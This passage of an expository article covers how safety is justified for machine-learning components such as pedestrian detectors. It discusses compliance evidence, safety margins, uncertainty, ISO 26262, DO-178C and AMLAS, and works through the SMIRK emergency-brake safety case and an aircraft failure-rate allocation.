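# Compliance Evidence, Risk Reduction and Safety Margins for Machine-Learning Components

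## Two ways to justify that a component is safe

A machine-learning component is one or more trained models, together with the processing around them, that engineers treat as a single part of a larger system. Examples include the camera unit that finds pedestrians for a car's emergency brake and the software that marks suspicious spots on a chest scan. If a component's errors can hurt people, whoever wants to use it has to justify that use, usually to a regulator or an independent assessor. Engineers already had two ways of doing this for bridges, boilers and aircraft, and they now apply both to machine-learning components.

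One way to justify that a component is safe is to state a requirement and show that the component meets it. The measurements, proofs and records used to show this are *compliance evidence*. The other way is to identify what can still go wrong, determine how much of that risk the designers can remove, and leave an allowance for the rest. *Risk reduction* means changing the design or use of the system to make harm less likely or less severe. The allowance is a *safety margin*, the distance that designers deliberately leave between the expected operating condition and the point of failure.

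An inspector can load a beam in a road bridge with the weight that the building code prescribes and record that it bends no further than the limit. The designer can also make the beam stronger than it strictly needs to be. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which by calculation bears twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The load test is solid evidence about this beam under this load, but it doesn't show that the beam would hold under an unexpectedly heavy convoy, or if the theory of how steel cracks is mistaken. The safety factor is meant to cover such cases, but nobody can tell from a factor of 2 how probable a collapse is. Real bridges are both tested and built with a safety factor, and codes often prescribe the factor as well as the load.

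Suppose a car's camera must detect at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight. The developers produce compliance evidence by running it on several thousand labelled images, counting the misses, and reporting the result. To reduce the risk to the pedestrians the camera still misses, the designers can add a radar, cap the car's speed where people walk, forbid use in fog, or have the car keep a longer braking distance than it would need if the camera never missed anyone. These measures don't make the camera more accurate, but fewer of its misses end in an injury.

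The camera is harder to justify than the beam because nobody can write down in full what a pedestrian looks like. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, point out that a formal specification of a learned model is generally not feasible, because the model learns its categories from the training data and these may differ from the ones the designers intended. Requirements on the camera therefore tend to be stated as a score it must reach on some set of images.

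A component can also pass every test and still hurt someone because the requirement was incomplete. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to get into the right lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement by cutting in front of a motorcyclist. The separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Khlaaf argues that AI developers often equate a system that does what they intended with a safe one, whereas safety engineers look for the harm a system can do while it meets its specification. Once someone has written down the lane-boundary rule, the car needs compliance evidence for that rule too.

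### The basic vocabulary

Terminology in this field varies between organisations. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards compiled its *Risk Lexicon* because several definitions of "risk", "hazard" and "harm" were in use.

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm, such as a car heading toward a person without braking. A missed detection is a camera error but not yet a hazard, because the car may be standing still or the radar may have detected the person. Khlaaf notes that the link between individual failures and accidents is far from obvious, and gives this as a reason safety engineers assess hazards.

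*Risk* is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. This definition closely follows the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the official online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and electronic equipment. The definition doesn't require multiplying probability by severity, but many disciplines do so and treat risk as an expected value, such as the expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that usage in risk analysis to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.

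*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given setting, and it varies widely. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) compares road traffic, with hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, to commercial aviation, with tens. In slides on IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, the IEC (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe product can still carry some risk. *Residual risk* is the risk left after all safety measures are in place. *Irreducible risk* is the part of the residual risk that no measure available at the time of the decision can remove. To decide whether the residual risk is low enough, some regulators set a numerical target and others require the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

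An *integrity level* is a grade that sets how much risk reduction or development rigour a function needs. The *IEC61508 Guide* distinguishes what a safety function does (brake when a person is ahead) from how likely the system is to perform it satisfactorily. Higher integrity means a lower likelihood of dangerous failure. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which the component is specified to work, such as driving below 50 kilometres an hour on dry roads in daylight. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases rarely rely on statistics alone. According to Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, industry currently uses quantitative arguments for some components and qualitative arguments for the rest.

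### Variability and lack of knowledge

Part of the risk from the camera comes from variability in the world, which is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. Pedestrians wear different coats, walk at different speeds and step out from behind different vans, and nobody can predict which of them a car will meet next. Another part comes from what the engineers don't know, such as how often the camera misses people in fog. This is called *epistemic* uncertainty. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, writes that people could remedy this lack of knowledge in principle, though gathering the knowledge may be intractable in practice.

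Structural engineers have long covered both kinds with a single safety factor. Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to compensate for: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of the failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with a probability distribution, at least away from the extremes. The other three sources are errors in the theory or in its application.

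Herd and colleagues offer a way to put a number on lack of knowledge for a detector. They took an object detector of the widely used YOLO family, ran it on the validation images of BDD100K, a large set of American driving scenes, and counted how many of the people in the images it found (its *recall*). Over all conditions pooled together it found 16,101 of 24,650, or 65 per cent. They then split the images by weather and time of day. For each situation they calculated an expected recall, which starts from a neutral guess of one half and moves towards the observed share as cases accumulate, and an uncertainty u, which for a hit-or-miss outcome is

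u = 2 / (N + 2)

where N is the number of cases.

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Expected recall | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The figure for fog is alarming, but it is also uncertain. Replacing the neutral starting guess with a pessimistic one lowers it to 0.22, and an optimistic one raises it to 0.28, while the clear-day figure hardly changes. With 198 foggy cases, u would have been 0.01. When Herd and colleagues calculated overall recall from the separate situations, they got 0.65, the same as from the pooled count, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. This is because the pooled count doesn't reflect how little evidence there is for rare situations or the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

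More test data reduces u but doesn't improve the detector. If the true recall in fog is 0.25, testing on a thousand more foggy images will only confirm it. To lower the risk, engineers can retrain the model on such images, add another sensor, or keep the car out of fog, and the test results help them choose. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that accurately estimating a failure rate takes a great deal of data when the component is reliable, because failures are then rare. It also notes that, with the current state of the art, a perception component may still miss an object altogether.

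Whether a risk is irreducible therefore depends on the means currently available. Lack of knowledge about fog may be irreducible this year because nobody has the images, and reducible next year. Some apparent variability also depends on the equipment. A person the camera cannot distinguish from a grey background may be clearly visible to a different sensor. A claim that a risk is irreducible should include a date and a list of the measures the engineers considered.

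A number like u may not capture every lack of knowledge. Some decision theorists think that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, a view that Varshney and Alemzadeh mention but decline to adopt. The numerical treatment seems to work well for fog at dawn, because someone had already put fog and dawn on the list of conditions. But a person carrying a mattress has no row in the table, and the value of u for the other rows doesn't grow to make up for that. Hansson raises the same difficulty about engineering calculations in general, saying it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

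### Safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty

The usual definition makes safety the opposite of risk, so lower risk means greater safety. Möller (2005) argued in *Analysing Safety* that this leaves out gaps in knowledge, because every risk evaluation is an estimate. For example, two braking systems might each have an estimated failure rate of one in a million uses. The first estimate comes from twenty years of service records, and the second from a simulation that the supplier finished last month. Most people would call the first system safer, though the two risk figures are equal.

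Hansson defends the same view with the example of a ship. Suppose a shipbuilder presents a convincing design for an unsinkable vessel, and a risk-benefit analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still include the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The example is persuasive, but the reasoning has no obvious limit, as it would also support a second set of lifeboats. Deciding how many precautions are enough requires some judgement about how far to trust the calculation.

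In the thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006), Möller argues from engineering practice that several common principles of safe design make little sense if safety is only the reduction of risk. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 such principles from the literature and sorted them into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh draw on this work to define safety as the reduction or minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty, where the unwanted outcomes are severe enough to count as harmful. On this definition, a test campaign can improve safety even if it leaves the estimated failure rate unchanged. Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal about knowledge and not a practical one, but it has a practical benefit: a designer who picks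 the better-understood option keeps the risk within tighter bounds.

Varshney and Alemzadeh use the definition to criticise the way developers normally train models. Training usually means minimising an average. The developer chooses a loss function L, which scores how far the prediction h(x) lies from the correct answer y, and looks for the model h with the smallest mean score over m training examples:

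R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this the empirical risk. It stands in for the true risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs and answers, which nobody can calculate because the distribution is unknown. Varshney and Alemzadeh grant that the method automatically lowers the probability of harm, an advantage that designers in other fields can't always count on. But they argue that it isn't enough, for several reasons.

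The training examples may come from a different distribution than the inputs in use. If nobody can identify the training distribution, the standard statistical corrections are unavailable. Even when the examples come from the right distribution, they may not include rare inputs, and on those inputs the model's output depends entirely on assumptions built into the learning method. An average is reliable only over many cases, so a model with an excellent long-run average may do much worse on the cases it actually meets. Varshney's example is a diagnostic model used for a handful of patients, where the largest error matters more than the mean. The loss function also measures the distance between two values rather than harm to people, so in training, a missed pedestrian five metres ahead can count exactly as much as one on the far side of a park.

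The strength of this argument depends on the component. Varshney divides applications into consequential ones with uncertain data and few predictions, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, and low-stakes ones at large scale, such as choosing the top story on a news page. A pedestrian camera doesn't fit either group well. A fleet of cars makes an enormous number of predictions, so the point about small numbers applies much less, but any single wrong prediction can kill someone. Developers can partly address the complaint about loss functions during training by giving nearby pedestrians more weight. The objection about rare inputs seems hardest to answer, because no weighting helps with examples that aren't in the data.

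### Systematic errors that have a probability

Safety engineers sort failures by their cause. A *random failure*, such as an electronic part wearing out, happens at a time that engineers can predict only as a probability. A *systematic failure* comes from a flaw in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, lists a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and incorrect sensor data as typical triggers. Engineers can fix a random failure by replacing the part, but they have to change the design, the documentation or the process to fix a systematic one, as Khlaaf stresses by quoting the automotive standard ISO 26262. They have therefore measured failure rates for hardware and mostly relied on disciplined development for software.

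Where does a trained model belong? Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, works it out in two steps. A model that has stopped learning is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same output. If it misses the person in one exact image today, it will miss the person in that image every time, and so will a second copy of the same model. Its errors are systematic. (A component that keeps learning while in use falls outside this description.) But the inputs arrive by chance. Some are common and some are rare, and each has a probability P(x) of being the next one. Pai defines the failure probability of the model f as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong:

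P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)

Here 1_f(x) equals 1 if the output for x is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. The chance lies wholly in P(x).

This hypothetical example uses invented numbers. The camera can record only five possible images, each with a person in it, and two cars running the same model drive on different routes.

| Image | Output | Probability, city route | Probability, country route |
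|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full daylight | Correct | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Person half hidden by a parked van | Wrong | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Person at night under a street lamp | Correct | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Person at night in dark clothes, no lamp | Wrong | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Person in light rain | Correct | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Failure probability** | | **0.05** | **0.31** |

On the city route the model fails with probability 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. On the country route the same model fails with probability 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31, about six times as often. A failure probability for a learned component is therefore meaningful only if the mix of inputs is stated, which is why Pai treats a careful description of P(x) as a key part of defining the operating domain.

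Real detectors behave the same way. Based on the measurements of Herd and colleagues, a car that met all its pedestrians on clear days would have an expected recall of 0.65, and one that met a tenth of them in fog at dawn or dusk would have 0.61, although the recall in fog was measured on little data. Their method assumes that the failure rate stays roughly constant within each situation. According to Pai's formula, this is true only if the mix within the situation also stays the same, such as the proportion of near and distant people. Dividing the situations more finely helps, but leaves fewer cases in each.

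Khlaaf would object to much of this. She thinks that measuring the safety of software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that cause the failures, and she expects the problem to be worse for machine-learning models. Pai's formula only partly answers the claim of infeasibility, because the probability is well defined but calculating it requires P(x), which engineers usually know only roughly. Khlaaf seems right about design flaws. An engineer can't tell what to repair from the figure 0.05, but can from the row about dark clothes on an unlit road. An assessor needs the total to compare the component with a target, and the developers need the list of failing inputs to improve it.

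### Tendencies, with no fixed names

Most safety standards contain both compliance evidence and risk reduction with margins. These are tendencies rather than rival schools. They have no agreed names, and few engineers would say they belong to one or the other. Mohseni and colleagues describe the usual sequence in engineering standards, in which developers first find and remove design errors, then analyse the probability and effect of the failures that could still occur. The IEC's notion of safety integrity covers dangerous failures, both random hardware failures and systematic ones. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, covers tolerable risk, repeated risk assessment and risk reduction, and validation in a single chapter on achieving tolerable risk.

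The balance between the two justifications varies, and machine-learning components change it. In civil aviation, Pai explains, the safety assessment gives each function a numerical limit on its failure probability and a level of development rigour, both based on how severe a failure would be. Until now the numerical limits have applied only to hardware. The software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process to find and correct errors. A machine-learning component is largely software, but testers can estimate its error rate, and Pai expects regulators to demand both development rigour and a numerical limit.

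## Evidence from the development process

Conventional safety standards prescribe how carefully developers must work on software rather than a failure rate for it, and they require more care where a failure could do more harm. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarise the reasoning behind the car industry's standard as the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable. The compliance evidence is therefore a record of the work, such as written requirements, review minutes and test logs.

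### Rigour in proportion to severity

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers first rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often cars are in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent an accident. The ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. Hazards that rate below A need only ordinary quality management. The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard and break it down into system, hardware and software requirements, which all inherit the goal's ASIL.

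Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, including coding rules, reviews, error handling and tests. The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each one. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give the example of graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced service when something breaks), which the standard recommends at levels A and B and highly recommends at C and D. It highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which separate units do the same job, only at D.

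Developers refine the safety goals into designs and then code, checking at each step that the new design agrees with the previous one. They then test larger and larger parts of the system. An assessor should be able to trace any line of code to the requirement it implements, the hazard behind that requirement, and the test that exercised the code.

The counterpart in civil aviation is DO-178C. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published it in 2011, and the European body EUROCAE published the same text as ED-12C. It defines five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software must satisfy 71 objectives, level D software 26, and level E software none. Many of the objectives concern traceability in both directions between requirements, code and tests. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must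 do much of the checking.

DO-178C also requires *structural coverage*, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a program should brake if the radar reports an object and the camera reports a person. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, which they can do here with one test where both reports are present and one where neither is. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That requires a test with the radar report alone and another with the camera report alone, and either would expose the mistake. If the tests derived from the requirements leave some code unexercised, a test is missing, a requirement is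 missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

### What fails for a trained model

All of this assumes a complete specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks, though Salay and Czarnecki show how much of one can be written. Being under eight feet tall is close to a necessary condition for being a pedestrian. Having a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and in a standing posture, is close to a sufficient one, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on concepts such as "leg", which nobody can specify in pixels either.

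Developers use a training set in place of a specification, which would cover every possible input. The training set covers only its own examples. Good results on those examples don't verify the model, because training adjusts the model until it fits them.

Traceability also fails, because the behaviour of a deep neural network is spread over millions of numerical parameters and no reviewer can point to the ones that implement a requirement about children. Researchers have developed many techniques for explaining what a network responds to, but Mohseni and colleagues observe that designers mainly use them to improve their networks and seldom to support a safety assessment. According to Salay and colleagues, retraining on slightly different data can produce a model that behaves similarly but has a very different internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier assessment.

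Developers can still calculate structural coverage for a neural network, but it provides very little evidence that testing was thorough. The program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so processing a single photograph of an empty road executes nearly all of it. Tests of a person detector could therefore reach almost full statement coverage without including an image of a person. Researchers have proposed measures for the network itself, such as *neuron coverage*, the share of its units that the test images activate. Neuron coverage is somewhat more useful because a low figure suggests that the test images are too similar. However, a high figure does not show that the detector is reliable, because a unit that activates in many correct daylight detections can still contribute to a missed detection at night.

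Salay and Czarnecki point out that under ISO 26262 every failure in a software unit test is serious, whatever the ASIL, because developers can in principle eliminate every software error on a known input. This rule is hard to apply to trained models, which developers release even though they normally get some test images wrong.

### How much of ISO 26262 was left

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only for individual software units and would connect the units with ordinary code, so they asked which of the 34 unit-level techniques still worked. Some worked unchanged, such as testing at the boundary values of an input. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through an implementation step by step. About 40 per cent of the 34 didn't apply.

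People have repeated that figure without stating its limits. Mohseni and colleagues cite it as the share of "software safety methods" that don't apply to machine-learning models. Forty per cent of the 34 techniques is about 14, and these are the ones written for program code, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. A neural network has no variable names, so losing that rule does no harm in itself. But the rule was meant to help reviewers understand a program, and a network is harder to understand than code.

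The later study by Salay and Czarnecki is more informative because it separates the two causes. For each ASIL they calculated the share of methods that remain usable,

S = Σ C(m) · R(m) / Σ R(m)

where C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if it doesn't, and R(m) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The averages over the four ASILs were as follows.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
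|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

Losing the specification removes about half of everything. Using an uninterpretable model hardly affects testing but removes three quarters of verification, which here means reviews, inspections and analyses of the design. A deep network for detecting pedestrians usually has both problems, and the study does not score that combination. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement of each method and on the first edition of the standard, which the second edition replaced in December 2018, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

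Salay and Czarnecki also proposed new requirements to fill the gaps. Developers should use machine learning only for functions they can't specify completely, such as detecting pedestrians. Detecting obstacles within 10 metres doesn't qualify, because it can be programmed using suitable sensors. When they do use machine learning, developers should specify the data and write the strongest partial specification of the function they can, for example that adding snow to an image must not change the answer. They should also check why a test passed, since a model can give the right answer for a wrong reason.

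### Documents written for machine learning

Standards bodies have since written their own documents. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published in January 2024, lists verification problems similar to those the earlier researchers listed: no specification in advance, behaviours that engineers can't separate from one another, limited test coverage, unpredictability, and drift over time. An annex examines how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI technology. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements that a developer could claim to comply with.

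TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards. In Class II, they can't fully apply those standards, but they can identify other methods that achieve the necessary properties. In Class III, no such methods are known. A second scale describes how the technology is used. At level A, it is part of the safety-related system. At level B, it is only a tool for developing that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making emergencies more frequent. At level D, it is separated well enough from the safety function that it can't affect it. TR 5469 subdivides levels A and B by whether the AI technology can make decisions automatically. A deep network that decides whether a car should brake would be at the most demanding level, and probably in Class II at best.

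ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety requirements for AI systems in road vehicles, as well as data, testing, the assurance argument, and measures during operation. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, as when a camera can't see in fog. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional type of ISO document.

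Two other projects were still in draft in early 2025, so their final content may differ. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series builds on TR 5469 and is meant to add requirements, along with guidance and examples. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard by SAE International and EUROCAE, covers the development and certification of aeronautical products that contain machine learning. It is meant to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves for software whose behaviour is learned from data.

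### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the most detailed public method for producing process evidence. The method has six stages that run alongside development, and is written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

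| Stage | What the developers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the component has to meet, given its role and surroundings | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable requirements on the model, and check the translation | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; data generation log; validation results |
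| 4. Learning | Train and select a model | Model development log; the model; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on its development | Verification log; verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Build the model into the system and test the whole | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour |

The translation in stage 2 is a large step. In the guidance's example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that the rectangle it draws around each person may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that contains the whole person. Testers can measure that on an image, but developers must use engineering judgement to decide whether the rule captures what the car needs, and justify that judgement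 in writing.

The data collected in stage 3 replace much of the missing specification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the data as an encoding of the component's specification, so the requirements on the data need the same scrutiny as any other requirements. If verification reveals conditions under which the model fails, the developers may have to repeat earlier stages by changing the requirements in stage 2, collecting more data in stage 3 and training the model again.

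Each AMLAS stage ends with an argument, which the developers write by filling in a template with their own claims and evidence. They then join the six arguments into a safety case for the component. Its top claim is that the component meets, in the defined environment, the safety requirements allocated to it. The case assumes that those requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support this assumption. AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as an input.

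### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. They believe this was the first complete application of AMLAS without its inventors, and they published the code, the data and the safety case. SMIRK's developers warn against ever using it in a real car.

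SMIRK's radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the software passes the camera image to a small YOLO network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the network finds a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules then checks for physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. The operating domain is very narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

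**Requirements.** The system's one safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. One is missing a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The other is "ghost braking" for something that isn't a pedestrian, which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract. The team derived one machine-learning safety requirement from each hazard, then refined the two into six performance and four robustness requirements. One robustness requirement is to identify pedestrians within 50 metres regardless of their appearance.

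**Data.** The team wrote 20 data requirements and generated the images by script. Eight simulated people each appeared in 616 scenarios that varied in speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road. The team split the images by character rather than at random, so the verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. This is a much harder test than using new images of characters from the training data. Engineers who hadn't helped develop the model led the verification.

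The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the image is unlike the training data, or *out of distribution*. SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, and then keeps rejecting that object in later images. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the background outweighed the difference between a person and a cone, so they switched to the part of the image around the detected object.

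Four of the performance requirements, tested on the verification data, gave these results.

| Requirement | Limit used | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m, per 100 images | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
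| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces too many false detections to meet the requirements, so SMIRK needs the monitor. SMIRK met the remaining two requirements. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres against a limit of 50, and it processed images fast enough.

For the system tests, the team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had slowed from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit them. Both runs passed because the test criterion required only that SMIRK start braking. In another 13 scenarios, with geometric shapes on a collision course, it never braked.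 Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements.

### What the monitor did to the construction worker

In the published figures for distances up to 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres, where there is least time to react.

The misses were also spread very unevenly across the three characters. With the monitor on, misses over all distances rose from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. The development data contained no construction worker, so the monitor, which rejects unfamiliar images, may well have rejected images of him because of his clothes. If he appeared in about a third of the close-range images, as the identical scripts for all three characters suggest, SMIRK missed him in roughly 2,600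 of 31,000 images, or a little over 8 per cent.

This doesn't formally breach the 7 per cent limit, which applies to all pedestrians together, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement to identify people regardless of their appearance. Borg and colleagues rechecked the performance limits for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found that the limits still held. Their error log covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's poor performance at close range, but not the construction worker. None of this appeared in the system tests, where SMIRK braked for the construction worker all four times.

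The extra misses might still be worth accepting, because SMIRK relies on the driver to stay alert, and an alert driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. To decide, the team would need to know how often the car meets construction workers and how often it meets traffic cones, which the safety case does not estimate.

The requirement about sequences has a smaller discrepancy. As written, in 99 per cent of five-image sequences the component must not miss a pedestrian more than once, so 1 per cent of sequences may fail. The results use a limit of 3 per cent. The observed failure rate of 2.3 per cent is within that limit but exceeds the 1 per cent in the written requirement. Without the monitor, SMIRK would have met both limits.

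### Completed activities and remaining risk

Borg and colleagues report that they produced all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes. The team was careful and unusually open, and reviewers from several companies formally inspected its requirements document. The two discrepancies remained despite this work. The main weakness of process evidence is that it shows people completed an activity but not how much risk the activity removed.

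The same is true of conventional software, but the assumption that rigour reduces risk is easier to defend there because developers can usually correct a fault found in review without changing the rest of the program. When testers find a weakness in a trained model, the developers may retrain it, which can change its behaviour on inputs that had raised no concern. They may also add a monitor, but SMIRK shows that a monitor can introduce its own errors.

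The limits in the requirements don't establish the link to risk either. SMIRK's limit of 93 per cent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed that SMIRK could reach it, but not that 93 per cent is safe enough. An assessor can verify every step from the requirement to the test result and still not know how many people the system would injure.

Defenders of process evidence can reply that it catches errors in the specification and the data that a test score misses, and SMIRK supports this too. Inspecting the requirements document led the team to add two of the four robustness requirements, those on size and appearance. The data review recorded that all the children and road workers in the simulator's catalogue were male. No test score could have revealed the absence of girls, because the test images came from the same catalogue. The team also realised that its simulated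 roads contain only what a script places there, so the detector had encountered hardly any of the objects that it might mistake for a person on a real road.

Even the problem with the construction worker is visible only because of the development process. The data requirements called for every type of pedestrian in the operating domain, so the testers reported men, women and children separately. The combined miss rate of 3.2 per cent does not show the problem, so outsiders would have had nothing to question if a developer had published only that number.

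Process evidence is most useful when it records what each activity found and what the developers changed in response. Inspections can sometimes also provide an estimate of how many defects they missed. Borg and colleagues used capture-recapture, a technique biologists developed for counting animals. In its simplest form, two reviewers read a document independently. If one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. There is also no established way to convert five undiscovered defects in a document into a probability that the car will hit someone.

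## From a system safety target to a requirement on the model

Engineers can start from a tolerable accident rate and calculate how often the model may be wrong, instead of borrowing a limit from a guidance document as SMIRK's developers did. Pai does this for an aircraft emergency braking system adapted from the one analysed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

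A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead while the aircraft taxis. A neural network searches each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of the airport, and a simple rule checks whether enough images contain one. If so, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

### Dividing up the permitted failures

An aircraft that passes a No Entry sign could enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or roll onto a road. Pilots look out for the signs themselves, so the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. Partly for this reason, Dmitriev and colleagues rated a failure of the alert as minor, a category for effects such as slightly more work for the crew. This rating sets the function's development assurance level and limits the average probability of failure to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

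Engineers divide such a limit among the possible causes with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down to its causes through "and" and "or" connections. If any one of several rare causes is enough to produce the event, their probabilities roughly add up, so the probabilities allotted to them must sum to no more than the limit. In Pai's tree, the unwanted event is a malfunction of the alert, which can come from a fault in the cockpit warning system, a random hardware failure, or the machine-learning component. Pai follows aviation practice in leaving out errors in conventional software, but departs from it by including the learned component.

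The allocation for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai assumes an average flight of four hours, which gives an overall limit of about 4 in 1,000, so missed signs take up roughly a tenth of it. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the allocation to 2 in 10,000. Pai still states this figure per flight, but it makes most sense as a limit for each sign, since two signs at 2 in 10,000 add up to the original 4 in 10,000.

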